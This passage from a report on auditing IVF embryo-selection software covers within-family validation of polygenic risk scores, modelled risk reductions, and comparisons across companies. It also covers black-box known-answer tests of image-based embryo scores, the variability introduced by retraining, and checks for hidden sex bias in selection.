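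The iDAScore trial followed only the first transfer, so it can't show the cumulative effect. Illingworth and colleagues expect cumulative results to be similar in both arms because the clinics did not use the score to reject embryos. But the freezing rule could add embryos, because laboratories in the software arm froze developed blastocysts that scored 5 or more as well as those that met the usual standard. Patients in that arm had an average of 4.80 frozen embryos, compared with 4.08 in the other. They also started with slightly more blastocysts and more often had frozen transfers, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. Keeping an extra embryo can raise a patient's chance of a baby, but moving an embryo up the list can do so only if she might stop before transferring them all.

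Discarding embryos with low scores has the opposite effect, as the last row of the table shows. Even in the lowest-scoring group of day-5 transfers in Lassen and colleagues' data, about 6 per cent implanted. European Medical Journal's *AI in Embryology* reports a study of embryos that looked good to embryologists but had low AI scores. Their pregnancy rate was 42.8 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for the clinic as a whole, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A clinic that had used the score as a cut-off would have thrown those embryos away. If a vendor recommends a cut-off, the auditor should ask how many embryos below it clinics have transferred and how many of those became babies. If clinics have transferred very few or none, the vendor can't know how many of the discarded embryos would have become babies.

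## Testing genetic risk scores whose outcomes lie decades away

Clinics can check an image score within weeks of a transfer, but checking a polygenic score for heart disease against transferred embryos will take decades. Adult siblings are the best substitute, because they are as closely related to each other as one couple's embryos are and many are old enough to have fallen ill. Biobanks, which store DNA alongside health records, hold data on tens of thousands of siblings.

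The auditor should first find out which of a company's predictions are polygenic. WAER (2026), a US public radio station, describes the screening sold by Herasight and its rivals as covering thousands of illnesses, from Tay-Sachs disease to diabetes. Tay-Sachs comes from a single gene, so it falls under PGT-M. The tests below are for polygenic predictions, such as diabetes risk, and Herasight has reported them for 17 diseases.

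### Why accuracy among strangers can mislead

Researchers build a polygenic score from a genome-wide association study, which compares the DNA of people with and without a disease. A variant that is more common among people with the disease gets a positive weight. Neighbouring variants are usually inherited together, so software adjusts the weights to avoid counting one signal several times. For type 2 diabetes, Herasight used data from about 250,000 people with the disease and 1.5 million without it, and its scores cover about 7.3 million variants.

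A person either has diabetes or doesn't, so researchers use a liability-threshold model, which assumes that an underlying tendency, called liability, follows a bell curve and that people whose liability exceeds a threshold develop the disease. A score's accuracy (r²) is the share of the variation in liability that it accounts for. *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021) puts the current upper limit for most diseases at about 0.10 and cites 0.30 as the highest realistic value for the foreseeable future.

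Companies usually measure r² among unrelated people, where it can be too high for three reasons. One is that people with different ancestry often live in different environments. If people in one region share both a variant and a poor diet, the variant will appear to cause some of the harm the diet does. Researchers correct for this statistically, but *Within-family validation of polygenic risk scores in the UK Biobank* still describes it as a central challenge in the field.

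The study also attributes some effects of the home to the child's DNA, because parents' genes can influence how they feed and educate their children, who inherit half of those genes. Embryos from one couple would all grow up in the same home, so this part of the score can't predict how they will differ. The problem seems worst for mental traits. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* lists several studies that found such family-level effects on cognitive abilities and education. Good results for diabetes in tests on siblings are therefore weak evidence for the intelligence predictions that Nucleus sells.

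People also tend to choose partners who resemble them, which geneticists call assortative mating. Children of two tall parents inherit height-raising variants from both sides. These variants then occur together more often than they would by chance, so the estimated effect of each one includes some of the others' effects.

Even a score with perfect weights would separate siblings less well than strangers, because siblings' scores differ less. A child's score is the average of the parents' scores plus a random part, which depends on which copy of each variant the child happens to inherit. If the score's variance in the population is r² and the parents' scores are independent, the variance of their average is

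(r² + r²) / 4 = r² / 2

The random part supplies the other half of the variance, and only that half differs between siblings. The standard deviation of the score among one couple's embryos is therefore r/√2. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* (Capalbo, de Wert and colleagues, 2024), a review, points out that half the population's variance is more than most people would guess, although some critics have argued that siblings' scores are too alike for selection to achieve anything.

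### Testing a score on siblings

Within-family validation tests whether a score predicts differences between siblings. It has five steps.

1. The developer fixes the weights, after removing the test families and their close relatives from the training data.
2. The auditor selects siblings who are old enough for the disease to have appeared. A healthy 45-year-old may still develop it.
3. The auditor scores each sibling and relates the difference in scores to the difference in health, using the equation below.
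4. The auditor repeats the analysis among unrelated people and divides the sibling slope by the population slope. A ratio of 1 means that the score loses nothing within families.
5. The auditor reports the ratio and its confidence interval separately for each disease and, where the numbers allow, for each ancestry.

For siblings 1 and 2, with scores S and outcomes Y, the equation in the third step is

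Y₁ − Y₂ = b(S₁ − S₂) + error

The slope b measures how much a difference in score changes the outcome. Anything that both siblings share, such as their ancestry or their parents' income, cancels out when the auditor subtracts one sibling's values from the other's. The remaining difference in score depends on which variants each sibling inherited by chance.

Pairs in which both siblings are healthy or both are ill provide little information, so the test needs many families. Among 20,000 sibling pairs, a disease that affects 1 per cent of people leaves at most about 400 useful pairs, while one that affects 10 per cent leaves up to 3,600. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* says that simple sibling differences were too imprecise for many of its diseases. The company instead used a method, developed by its team member Alexander Strudwick Young, that reconstructs parents'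 scores from the family's genetic data. This method gets more information from each family but requires further assumptions about inheritance and how people choose partners.

A finding of "no significant loss" within families is weak evidence when the sample is small. If the ratio of a score's effect within families to its effect in the general population is 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 1.3, the score may lose nothing within families, or it may lose 40 per cent of its effect. Orchid's *Using Genetic Risk Scores to compare disease risk within families* reports that direct genetic effects explain almost all of the disease reduction its scores predict. According to Herasight, Orchid had published this within-family test for only 6 of the 12 diseases it offered. The auditor should ask for the confidence interval for every disease the company offers.

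### How much selection lowers the risk

Suppose a couple transfers the embryo with the lowest score. The expected fall in liability, in standard deviations, is

gain = k × r/√2

Here k is how far the best of several random draws lies from the average, measured in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. With five embryos and an r² of 0.10, r is 0.316, the standard deviation among siblings is 0.224, and the gain is 0.26. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, which is critical of the industry, also uses the score's spread and accuracy within families to calculate the benefit.

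A disease that affects 10 per cent of people has its threshold 1.28 standard deviations above average liability. Lowering average liability by 0.26 standard deviations puts the threshold 1.54 above the new average, and 6.2 per cent of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The chosen embryos also vary less than random ones, because selection has removed the high scores, and this lowers the average risk slightly further, to 5.9 per cent.

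The relative reduction is 41 per cent and the absolute reduction is 4.1 percentage points, so about 24 couples would have to select embryos to prevent one case. A shift of only about a quarter of a standard deviation produces such a large relative reduction because many affected people are just over the threshold. In this example, 38 per cent exceed it by less than 0.26 standard deviations. Selection moves such a person just below the threshold. This matters a great deal if the disease is either present or absent, but if it is a matter of degree, like high blood sugar, the person may avoid the diagnosis and still be almost as ill.

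This example generously assumes that the score works as well among siblings as among strangers and that every transferred embryo becomes a baby. *PEStimate* (Klausner, Revital and colleagues, 2026) describes a free calculator that drops the second assumption. If the best-scoring embryo fails to implant, the couple moves to the next, so the relevant number is how many embryos could become babies. Klausner and colleagues prove that putting the average number of births into the formula still overstates the benefit, because each extra embryo adds less than the one before.

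The table applies their approach to the 10 per cent disease. The columns with an r² of 0.05 are for a score whose slope among siblings is 71 per cent of its slope among strangers, which halves r². The last two columns assume that half of all transfers fail and that the couple eventually has a baby.

| Embryos | r² 0.10, all transfers succeed | r² 0.05, all transfers succeed | r² 0.10, half fail | r² 0.05, half fail |
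|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.9% | 7.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 7.7% | 8.6% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 8.4% | 9.3% | 9.5% |

The invented patient had five blastocysts, but only B and D are eligible for transfer. If the disease affects 10 per cent of people and the score's r² is 0.10, using the score to choose between two embryos lowers the average risk from 10 to 9.3 per cent, after allowing for failed transfers. About 136 patients in her position would have to use the score to prevent one case. A company that quoted her the 41 per cent reduction for five embryos would overstate her benefit, because she can choose between only two. Errors in reading the embryos' DNA would reduce the benefit a little further.

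Couples with a family history can gain more. Klausner and colleagues consider a couple with high risk scores, one child with type 1 diabetes and five chromosomally normal embryos. With an r² of 0.25, selection lowers the next child's risk from 4.45 to 2.24 per cent. In another case, one parent has schizophrenia and the couple would have four normal embryos on average. With an r² of 0.07, selection lowers the child's risk from 7.95 to 6.43 per cent.

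The benefit also depends on the rule for using the score. Lencz and colleagues found that excluding only embryos in the top 2 per cent of risk lowers the average risk by less than a tenth with scores as accurate as those of 2021, because most people who develop a disease don't have extreme scores. In Klausner and colleagues' heart disease example, excluding the top 10 per cent lowers the risk only from 8.3 to 7.91 per cent for a couple with two potential births. An auditor who finds such a cut-off in the merging step should ask why the software discards embryos for so little benefit.

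The companies' own calculators can overstate the gain as well. Genomic Prediction bases its calculator on unrelated people, whose scores vary more than siblings' scores do. Herasight estimates that this raised the advertised reduction for type 2 diabetes from about 27 to 38 per cent. The increase is a factor of about √2, as expected if siblings' scores have half the variance of unrelated people's. Herasight is a competitor, but Klausner and colleagues, who work at universities and a medical institute, make the same criticism.

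### The Herasight and Cordogan studies

Two preprints contain the broadest recent sibling tests. Moore, Davidson and colleagues (August 2025) published Herasight's results in *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks*. Cordogan, Starr and colleagues (October 2025) published *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores*.

| | Moore and colleagues | Cordogan and colleagues |
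|---|---|---|
| Diseases | 17 | 9 |
| Highest r² (type 2 diabetes) | 0.21 | 0.229 |
| Scores that held up within families | 16 | 8 |
| Modelled benefit | Type 2 diabetes, ten embryos, both parents affected: 12 to 20 percentage points | Five normal embryos, European ancestry: 27 to 67% relative reduction, depending on the disease |

Cordogan and colleagues tested their scores on 40,872 siblings from 18,840 families, a large sample for this kind of work, but the number of useful sibling pairs must vary greatly between their diseases, which range from hypertension to type 1 diabetes. The osteoporosis score was the exception in Herasight's results, predicting less well within families than in the population. The company says its predictions for that disease need adjusting downwards. An auditor can check whether customers' reports include the adjustment.

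The results are good evidence that these disease scores mostly reflect the child's own DNA rather than the family's circumstances. They also suggest that scores for physical diseases seldom lose much accuracy within families, so the r² 0.05 columns in the table may be too pessimistic for a well-built score. The modelled benefits are still not typical, because few patients have ten embryos and a partner who shares their diabetes. Klausner and colleagues say that all existing estimates of risk reduction assumed every transferred embryo would be born. If Cordogan and colleagues' modelling made the same assumption, their range of 27 to 67 per cent is too high for real patients.

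The evidence on ancestry is weaker. A score's accuracy falls as the couple's ancestry gets further from that of the people in the training data, who are mostly European. Herasight measured this decline across eight ancestry groups. It reports better results than earlier methods, particularly for African and East Asian populations, but says gaps remain, especially for African populations. Cordogan and colleagues tested their scores in All of Us, a US biobank, and report that they "maintained significant statistical power in non-European groups". A score can predict significantly better than chance in a group and still be much less accurate than it is for Europeans. A clinic whose patients are mostly South Asian needs the r² for South Asians, preferably measured in siblings, and risk estimates adjusted for it.

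Both teams have commercial ties. Herasight sells the scores that Moore and colleagues tested. Cordogan's co-authors include Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus, and Nathan Treff. *Utility and First Clinical Application of Screening Embryos for Polygenic Disease Risk* (Treff, Eccles and colleagues, 2019) lists Treff as working at Genomic Prediction. Similar conclusions from rival companies are mildly reassuring, since each company would gain from exposing the other's mistakes. But FinnGen, a Finnish biobank project, lists both preprints among its publications, so the two studies' training data probably overlap.

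No independent group appears to have published a test of either set of weights. *Sibling validation of polygenic risk scores and complex trait prediction* (Lello, Raben and Hsu, 2020) tested 26 predictors on tens of thousands of siblings in the UK Biobank and found that they usually kept most of their predictive power. This earlier study also had a company connection through Steve Hsu, whom Live Science identifies as a co-founder of Genomic Prediction.

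*A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, by Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), comes closest to an independent check. The team works at a hospital and a university in Changsha, China, and declares no conflicts of interest. They tested three published breast cancer scores on 74 women with the disease and 110 unaffected sisters, each older than her sister had been at diagnosis. The best score had an AUC of 0.60 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.52 to 0.68), so it might be barely better than chance. The analysis seems to pool all the women. If so, the AUC also compares women from different families. These were not the companies' scores, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts the two preprints.

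Wang and colleagues then applied a score to 1,722 embryos from 310 cycles of single-gene testing. Only 55 per cent of the cycles had three or more transferable embryos. Choosing by score instead of appearance lowered the chosen embryo's average risk ranking by 12 percentile points, or 10 when the clinic also tested chromosomes. The researchers stress that a lower ranking does not necessarily mean less disease.

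### Comparing several companies on the same embryos

Two scores can be equally accurate and still rank different embryos first. Clifton, Collister and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing agreement between different polygenic risk scores in the UK Biobank*, compared two published scores each for breast cancer, hypertension and dementia. The AUCs were almost identical within each pair, yet at least 20 per cent of the variants in the older score had no equivalent in the newer one. AUC summarises performance across a whole population, so it can't show whether two scores would rank one family's embryos the same way.

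Medical Xpress' *Polygenic risk scores give inaccurate and highly inconsistent results in embryo selection* (2024) describes a more direct test. Shinichi Namba of the University of Tokyo and his colleagues simulated couples from 1,000 people in a Japanese biobank, with ten embryos per couple. They ranked the embryos for adult height and type 2 diabetes using six common methods of building scores. No two methods ranked the same embryo first more than half the time, and an embryo ranked first by one method could be ranked last by another. Repeating a single method also changed the ranking.

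Imperfect embryo scores can disagree often while each still lowers the average risk, so Namba's conclusion that they are "basically worthless at present" goes too far. Two methods choosing at random would agree on one embryo in ten. Suppose a new version of a score keeps all the information in the old one and raises r² from 0.05 to 0.10. The correlation between the two versions is then about 0.71, and the top embryo of five stays on top only a little more than half the time, even though both versions contain real information. Because scores can disagree this much, nobody should describe one embryo as "the healthiest" based on a single company's ranking.

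Some methods of setting a score's weights involve random sampling, so rebuilding the score changes it. But once a company has fixed the weights, submitting the same file twice should always give the same result. If it doesn't, the auditor should ask whether the company rebuilt the score between submissions.

No published study appears to have sent the same embryos to several commercial providers. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* compares the companies' claimed risk reductions without verifying them. An auditor could compare the companies' scores for the same embryos without seeing any company's weights.

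The auditor would start with stored genetic data from past IVF cycles, used with the patients' consent, and send identical files to each company under coded names, including some files twice. If a company insists on processing DNA in its own laboratory, the auditor should report that any disagreement may reflect differences between laboratories as well as between scores. For each family, the auditor records whether the companies choose the same embryo, then compares the agreement rate with chance, which is 20 per cent for five embryos. The companies must all predict the same quantity, since lifetime risk of diabetes is different from risk by age 60, though the two may rank the embryos alike.

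The reports themselves can reveal the accuracy that each company is assuming. Under the liability-threshold model, if someone's score is z standard deviations above average and t is the disease threshold, then

risk = Φ((r × z − t) / √(1 − r²))

Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. For the disease that affects 10 per cent of people, t is 1.28. A company that reports a 25 per cent risk for someone whose score is two standard deviations above average is assuming an r² of about 0.10. If it reported 20 per cent, it would be assuming about 0.05. The auditor can calculate r from several reports and compare the results with each other and with the published accuracy.

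Herasight calculated the r² implied by five customer reports from Nucleus, all for adults and dated up to June 2025. For schizophrenia, the implied r² ranged from 0 to 0.05. Rounding or adjustments for ancestry might explain some of the variation, but Nucleus owes its customers an explanation. Herasight also recognized several of the scores as published ones with public weights, tested them in the UK Biobank and found that most were less accurate than the reports implied. For attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, the reports implied an r² of at least 0.04, but Herasight's reconstruction of the 12-variant score did no better than chance.

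Because Herasight competes with Nucleus, an auditor should repeat the calculation rather than cite it. The reports also predate Cordogan and colleagues' preprint, so Nucleus may have changed its scores since then.

The auditor also needs to put published accuracy figures on the same scale before comparing them. According to Herasight, Orchid's reported accuracy for several diseases came from models that included age. Age predicts type 2 diabetes well but can't help choose between embryos, just as the mother's age can't in an image score. Taken at face value, Orchid's diabetes figure corresponded to an r² of about 0.17, but another Orchid figure, which measured the effect of the genetic score alone, implied about 0.05. Herasight says Orchid later added a figure without age for Alzheimer's disease.

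Different companies' scores can agree and still be wrong, because the companies may have trained on the same biobanks. To test accuracy, the auditor needs adult siblings whose health is already known. In pairs where only one sibling has the disease, a useless score will be higher for the affected sibling half the time. If the true figure is 60 per cent, the auditor needs about 200 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of telling the score from a useless one. If it is 55 per cent, the auditor needs about 780. Showing that one company's score is better than another's would usually take many more pairs. An independent body should hold the health records until every company has returned its scores.

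### The dispute over sibling evidence

Defenders of the technology say that siblings already provide the necessary experiment. Each sibling receives genetic variants by chance, much as a computer randomly assigns patients in a trial, and researchers can observe the outcomes in siblings who are old enough. Herasight says its within-family tests show that its predictors "work for their intended purpose in embryo screening". On this view, waiting until the 2080s would deny a generation of children a benefit that researchers can measure now.

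A conventional trial would be hard to run. To detect a fall in risk from 10 to 7.5 per cent with 80 per cent power, researchers would need about 2,000 children born after selection and 2,000 born without it. They would have to follow both groups for most of their lives, and the scores would be obsolete long before the results arrived.

Professional bodies reply that a prediction is not a clinical benefit. Writing for the European Society of Human Genetics, Forzano, Antonova and colleagues (2022) object in *The use of polygenic risk scores in pre-implantation genetic testing* that no clinical research has assessed how well the scores work in embryos. Klausner and colleagues list other criticisms, including small absolute reductions in risk, lower accuracy outside European populations and the loss of viable embryos. Fertile couples may also go through IVF solely to use the scores, and accuracy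 may change over time.

The two sides are partly defending different claims, and each kind of evidence reaches only some of them.

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy among unrelated adults | The score predicts disease in that population | Whether it separates siblings |
| Accuracy among adult siblings | Inherited differences between siblings predict who falls ill | Other ancestries, later generations and diseases outside the test |
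| Sibling tests within one ancestry | The score works for couples of that ancestry | How well it works for couples of mixed ancestry |
| Liability-threshold calculation | The average reduction in risk, if the inputs are right | Whether the inputs are right |
| Follow-up of children born after selection | What happened to their health | Whether selection caused it, unless there is a fair comparison group |

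The defenders are right about the first step of the argument, because sibling evidence can show, without decades of waiting, that a score separates brothers and sisters for genetic reasons. If a lifelong trial were required before accepting even this much, no embryo test for a late-onset disease could meet the standard.

The comparison with a randomised trial has limits. Veller et al. (2024) point out in *Causal interpretations of family GWAS in the presence of heterogeneous effects* that inheritance randomises a variant only if at least one parent carries two different versions of it. Other families provide no information about that variant's effect, so each family tests a different part of the score. If a variant's effect depends on other genes or on the environment, the average slope across families may be a biased estimate of its causal effect. The sibling results are still useful, but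 a company can't treat the slope as exact for every couple.

The siblings in biobanks also grew up decades ago. Someone born in 2026 will eat different food and take different medicines, and a score that predicted heart disease in people born in 1950 may predict it less well in them. If a cheap drug prevents most heart disease by 2070, the absolute benefit of selection could shrink even if the score ranks siblings as accurately as before. The auditor can look for warning signs by comparing the score's accuracy in older and younger generations of siblings, but no test on existing people can establish how well it will work for people born now.

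Cross-trait harm is easier to investigate now. A variant that lowers the risk of one disease can raise the risk of another, so the embryo with the lowest score for the first may have a higher risk of the second. Klausner and colleagues cite analyses of UK Biobank siblings that predicted large reductions in risk even when selection covered many diseases at once. This suggests that, among the diseases included, harmful trade-offs don't usually cancel the benefits. Herasight interprets one of these analyses, by researchers linked to Genomic Prediction, less favourably. For 11 of 20 diseases, the reduction between siblings was not significantly different from zero, and for some the estimate was an increase in risk.

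An auditor can run the same kind of test on the rule a clinic uses. The auditor applies the rule to sets of adult siblings in a biobank and compares the siblings it would have selected with the others on every disease in their health records, including diseases the company doesn't sell a score for. With hundreds of diseases, some differences will appear by chance, so the auditor should name the most important diseases in advance and check any unexpected differences in a second biobank. The test will miss conditions that biobanks record badly and severe illness that kept a sibling from joining the biobank.

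## Probing the system with cases whose right answer is known

An auditor can know some of how a system should behave without knowing which embryo would have become the healthiest child. For example, two copies of one photograph should get the same score. Tests like this use constructed cases, which are inputs the auditor makes or alters so that the correct behaviour is known beforehand. Most of these tests need only black-box access. They give results the same day and put no embryo at risk.

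Many known-answer tests check that the output stays the same after a change that shouldn't matter. A program that gave every embryo a score of 5 would pass all of those, so the auditor also needs to test changes that should alter the output. For example, replacing a healthy blastocyst's video with one of an embryo that stopped growing on day 3 should lower the score sharply.

### Eight tests

The auditor starts with real cohorts from past cycles, used with the patients' consent and disguised as routine work. Before each test, the auditor writes down the expected result and the largest acceptable deviation from it.

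1. Submit the same embryo twice. An identical file should get an identical score. If it doesn't, the software may contain a random step, or the vendor may have changed the version between runs. Two photographs taken a few minutes apart should get scores within the agreed tolerance.
2. Rotate the image or crop it differently. An embryo has no top or bottom in its dish, so the score should barely move. A large change suggests that the model relies on the embryo's position in the frame or on the background.
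3. Change the order of the cohort. If the file lists D before B instead of after, the scores and the ranking should stay the same. If the ranking changes, the software may be breaking ties by position in the list.
4. Add a duplicate. Both copies of D should get the same score, and the order of B and D should not change. If it does, the choice between two embryos depends on which others are in the file.
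5. Change the clinic label. The image score should stay the same unless the vendor has documented a reason for a change, such as a correction for the make of incubator. An unexplained change suggests that the software uses the clinic's past success rate.
6. Alter one genetic variant with a known effect. Adding a copy of APOE ε4, a common variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, should raise the predicted risk. If the risk stays the same, the software may not be reading that position. If it falls, the software may be counting the wrong version of the variant.
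7. Withhold an input. If the auditor deletes D's polygenic score, the system should report the gap and keep D in the list. If D disappears or drops to the bottom, the software is treating missing data as a bad result.
8. Submit material that the system should refuse, such as a photograph of an empty well, a day-3 embryo sent to a day-5 model, or DNA data from another couple's embryo. The system should give a reason for refusing. If it returns an ordinary score, it may do the same with a real patient's spoiled or mislabelled file.

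The developer's training method affects how much the rotation test can show. In *Robust and generalizable embryo selection based on artificial intelligence*, Berntsen, Rimestad and colleagues (2022) report training the first version of iDAScore on altered copies of its videos. They rotated the videos by up to 10 degrees, shifted them by up to 10 per cent, changed their size and brightness, and flipped them horizontally. A stable score after a 5-degree turn therefore shows only that this training worked. A 90-degree turn is a harder test, but it also rotates the lighting, which stays fixed in a real incubator. A failure at 90 degrees is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model misjudges patients' embryos.

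The duplicate test can expose a weakness in the merging step. Suppose the step ranks the embryos by image score, ranks them again by polygenic risk, adds the two ranks and picks the lowest total. With only B and D in the file, B comes first on image and second on risk, and D comes second on image and first on risk, so they tie at 3. If the auditor adds a copy of D, B drops to third on risk and its total rises to 4, while D's stays at 3, so D wins. Adding a copy of B instead would make B win. A real sibling embryo that resembled D would have the same effect as a copy of D, even if the clinic could never transfer that sibling.

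A system that accepts incomplete records may still handle them badly. European Medical Journal describes a general-purpose AI model that judged embryos without clinical information. Most of its errors were false negatives, so it was too pessimistic. If a clinic used such a model with a cut-off, a patient could lose a usable embryo because of missing records.

### When one model scores the same embryo again

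*Application of a methodological framework for the development and multicenter validation* (Gilboa et al., 2025) sets out a four-step method for building a reliable embryo model and applies it to a product from the Israeli company AIVF. The steps are to collect data that represent the intended use, build the model, test it on varied data, and compare its scores with the features embryologists grade. The researchers trained the model on 16,935 embryos from three clinics, then tested it on other patients from those clinics and on patients from seven new ones.

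Among transferred embryos with known outcomes, the AUC was 0.630 at the training clinics and 0.659 at the new ones. Both values are modest, and their confidence intervals overlap, so the score predicted outcomes about equally well in both places. This supports the claim that the model works outside the clinics that supplied its training data. AIVF paid the salaries of several of the researchers. The researchers present the study as groundwork for prospective trials.

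The paper says a validation should demonstrate repeatability, but its results concern consistency between groups of patients. A score can have the same AUC in ten clinics and still change when an embryologist photographs the same embryo again, so an auditor has to test repeatability separately.

An auditor could test AIVF's system by removing frames from a blastocyst video and comparing the ratings. The network scores each frame separately, and Gilboa and colleagues say that these scores fluctuate. A later step smooths them into one rating from 1.0 to 9.9. The incubators in the study took pictures every 5 to 15 minutes, so an auditor could remove two of every three frames from a video shot at 5-minute intervals. The result would look like an ordinary video shot at 15-minute intervals, and the rating should hardly change. The auditor should also ask for the scores of individual frames, since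 the smoothing could hide a wide spread.

The same product shows why the refusal test needs care. It scores only embryos that have spent at least 105 hours in culture, so it should return no score for a video that stops at 100 hours. It gives the minimum score of 1.0 to an embryo that never became a blastocyst. If it also gave 1.0 to an empty well, the clinic couldn't tell whether the imaging had failed or the embryo had failed to develop.

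How much variation is acceptable depends on how close the embryos are. Let s be the standard deviation of the difference between two scores of the same embryo, and d the true gap between two siblings. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance that a new set of photographs puts the siblings in the wrong order is

Φ(−d/s)

Suppose s is 0.7 points. B and D are 1.9 points apart, so the photographs would reverse their order about once in 300 times. For two embryos 0.7 points apart, the order would reverse about once in six. A clinic using this product could reasonably treat embryos less than a point apart as tied and choose between them on other grounds.

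### When the developer trains the same design again

A deployed model can give the same answer every time it sees the same input, even if some of those answers depend on chance during training. Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and presents the cases in random order. Retraining the same design on the same data will therefore produce a network with different weights, which may have the same AUC but rank some sibling embryos differently.

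If the two networks' scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ among siblings, the chance that they prefer the same one of two embryos is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

A correlation of 0.9 gives only 86 per cent agreement, so about one patient in seven with two eligible embryos would get a different first transfer because of chance differences in training. At a correlation of 0.7, it would be one in four.

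As with polygenic scores, similar AUCs can hide such differences. Berntsen and colleagues trained versions of iDAScore on three mixtures of cases. Two contained only transferred embryos, and the third also included discarded ones. On transferred embryos, the average AUCs were 0.680, 0.686 and 0.687, with no significant difference. But the versions trained only on transferred embryos gave many discarded embryos scores as high as those of transferred ones, while training on the third mixture separated the two groups more clearly. An auditor therefore can't infer from similar AUCs that two models would discard the same embryos. The experiment doesn't measure the effect of retraining alone, because the researchers changed the training mixture as well as the random start.

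The auditor needs the vendor's help to measure directly how much the random seed used in training affects the model's decisions. The vendor trains perhaps ten copies of the model, changing only the seed, and the auditor submits the same cohorts to each. The auditor then counts how often the copies disagree about which embryo ranks first, and how often an embryo passes the cut-off in one copy and fails in another. The second count matters more, because a patient can still use an embryo that ranks second. If the vendor won't retrain the model, the auditor can compare successive releases, although the vendor may also have changed the data and the design.

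If copies of the model trained from different random starts often disagreed about which embryo is better, that would mean the training data don't determine the answer. The vendor could then average the scores of several copies, which reduces the influence of any one random start, or show close embryos as tied. Such disagreement matters especially to patients with frozen embryos, because the clinic may rank their embryos again after an update.

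### Looking for a criterion nobody asked for

A system that gives perfectly repeatable results may still be applying a rule that neither the parents nor the clinic wanted. The most direct test is to copy a past cohort, change only the recorded sex, ancestry, payment tier or clinic, and submit both versions. The results should usually be the same.

The auditor first has to decide which changes to a case may properly change the output. Because a polygenic score's accuracy depends on ancestry, changing a couple's recorded ancestry may properly change the risk figures. If the company uses separate weights for each population, the order of the embryos may change too. A higher payment tier may buy more tests, so the auditor should give identical test results to both versions of a case when comparing tiers. Any remaining difference means that patients who pay more get a different selection rule,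 and the clinic should be able to explain why.

This method works for fields in a record, but the auditor can't change an embryo's sex in a photograph. For criteria that may be hidden in an image, the auditor can study past decisions instead, by fitting a simple model that predicts which embryo the system chose from each cohort. Each embryo gets a value

v = a × image score + b × polygenic score + c × male

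where "male" is 1 for a male embryo and 0 for a female one. The chance that the system chooses embryo j from a patient's eligible embryos is then

exp(vⱼ) / (exp(v₁) + exp(v₂) + … + exp(vₙ))

Software finds the values of a, b and c that best fit the record, a method called conditional logistic regression. If the confidence interval for c excludes zero, sex still predicts the choice after allowing for the two scores. With c = 0.16, for example, the system would choose a male embryo over a female sibling with the same scores 54 per cent of the time.

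The auditor should fit the model twice, once with the image score and once without it. Suppose the image model scores male embryos higher and the merging step ignores sex. With the image score in the equation, c will be near zero because the score already accounts for the preference, so an auditor who fitted only this version would clear a system that selects more males. Without the image score, c will be positive.

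The auditor can also test the simple model on decisions left out of the fitting. If it predicts most of the system's choices, it probably captures the main criteria. If it does little better than chance, something else is driving the choices, and c near zero is weak reassurance.

Sibling embryos share their parents' ancestry, payment tier and clinic, so these cancel out of the equation and can't predict which sibling the system picks. They could still affect how many embryos it discards or how heavily it weighs each score. The auditor can fit the equation separately for each payment tier and compare a and b across tiers. But patients on different tiers may also differ in age or in how many normal embryos they have, so altering these criteria in the record gives clearer evidence.

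### Does selection favour male embryos?

Sex is a useful worked example because the chromosome test shows it for nearly every biopsied embryo, and ordinary grading may unintentionally favour males.

*Live Birth Sex Ratio after In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* pools births from three large studies. After blastocyst transfer, 22,813 of 42,587 babies were boys, or 53.6 per cent (the paper prints 53.4). After transfer at the cleavage stage, when the embryo is two or three days old, 16,814 of 33,845 were boys, or 49.7 per cent. *Factors affecting male-to-female ratio at birth in frozen-thawed embryo transfer cycles* cites a natural share of boys of about 51.2 per cent, from more than 800,000 Danish births.

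Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Sex ratio shift after frozen single blastocyst transfer*, compared the sex of babies born at two centres in China with the grades embryologists had given the embryos. In a matched group of 2,373 births, 61.7 per cent of babies from embryos with the best trophectoderm grade were boys, compared with 49.4 per cent of those from embryos with the worst. The grade of the inner cell mass made no significant difference. A clinic that prefers embryos with a good trophectoderm could therefore end up choosing more males.

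Helen O'Neill, a researcher at University College London, suggests in The Persistent's *IVF might be making more boys* that the cause is how fast embryos develop. Embryologists favour fast development, and female embryos may be slower because they have to switch off one of their two X chromosomes. The evidence for this is mixed. The review *Time-Lapse Embryo culture* lists several studies in which male embryos reached some early stages sooner, but also one study of 81 births in which males took longer to become blastocysts. *Marginal differences in preimplantation morphokinetics between conventional IVF and ICSI* found almost the same average biopsy day for 109 male and 103 female blastocysts (5.30 and 5.32), though that sample is probably too small to detect a difference of less than about four hours. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also found nearly the same share of boys after transfers of day-5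 and day-6 blastocysts in the matched births they analysed.

The closest evidence on the scores themselves comes from a preprint, *Embryo selection tools in IVF can favour XY embryos*, which compared three grading methods on 1,334 embryos of known sex. Male (XY) embryos got higher grades from embryologists and higher scores from KIDScore D3, a Vitrolife model based on developmental timings. CHLOE EQ, a deep-learning score from Fairtility, showed no such difference. Simulations in the preprint suggest that the bias could modestly change the share of boys born in countries where IVF is common.

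An earlier abstract, *Embryo selection algorithms, including manual morphological grading and AI-based algorithms* (2024), reports the same pattern in 1,411 embryos from one centre, which may include many of the same embryos. The difference was statistically significant for manual grading (p < 0.00001) and, less strongly, for KIDScore D3 (p = 0.018), but not for CHLOE EQ (p = 0.208). The preprint concludes that selection without sex bias is achievable, but a non-significant result doesn't show that CHLOE EQ is free of bias, or even that it is less biased than KIDScore D3. Showing that it is less biased would require a direct comparison of the two differences.

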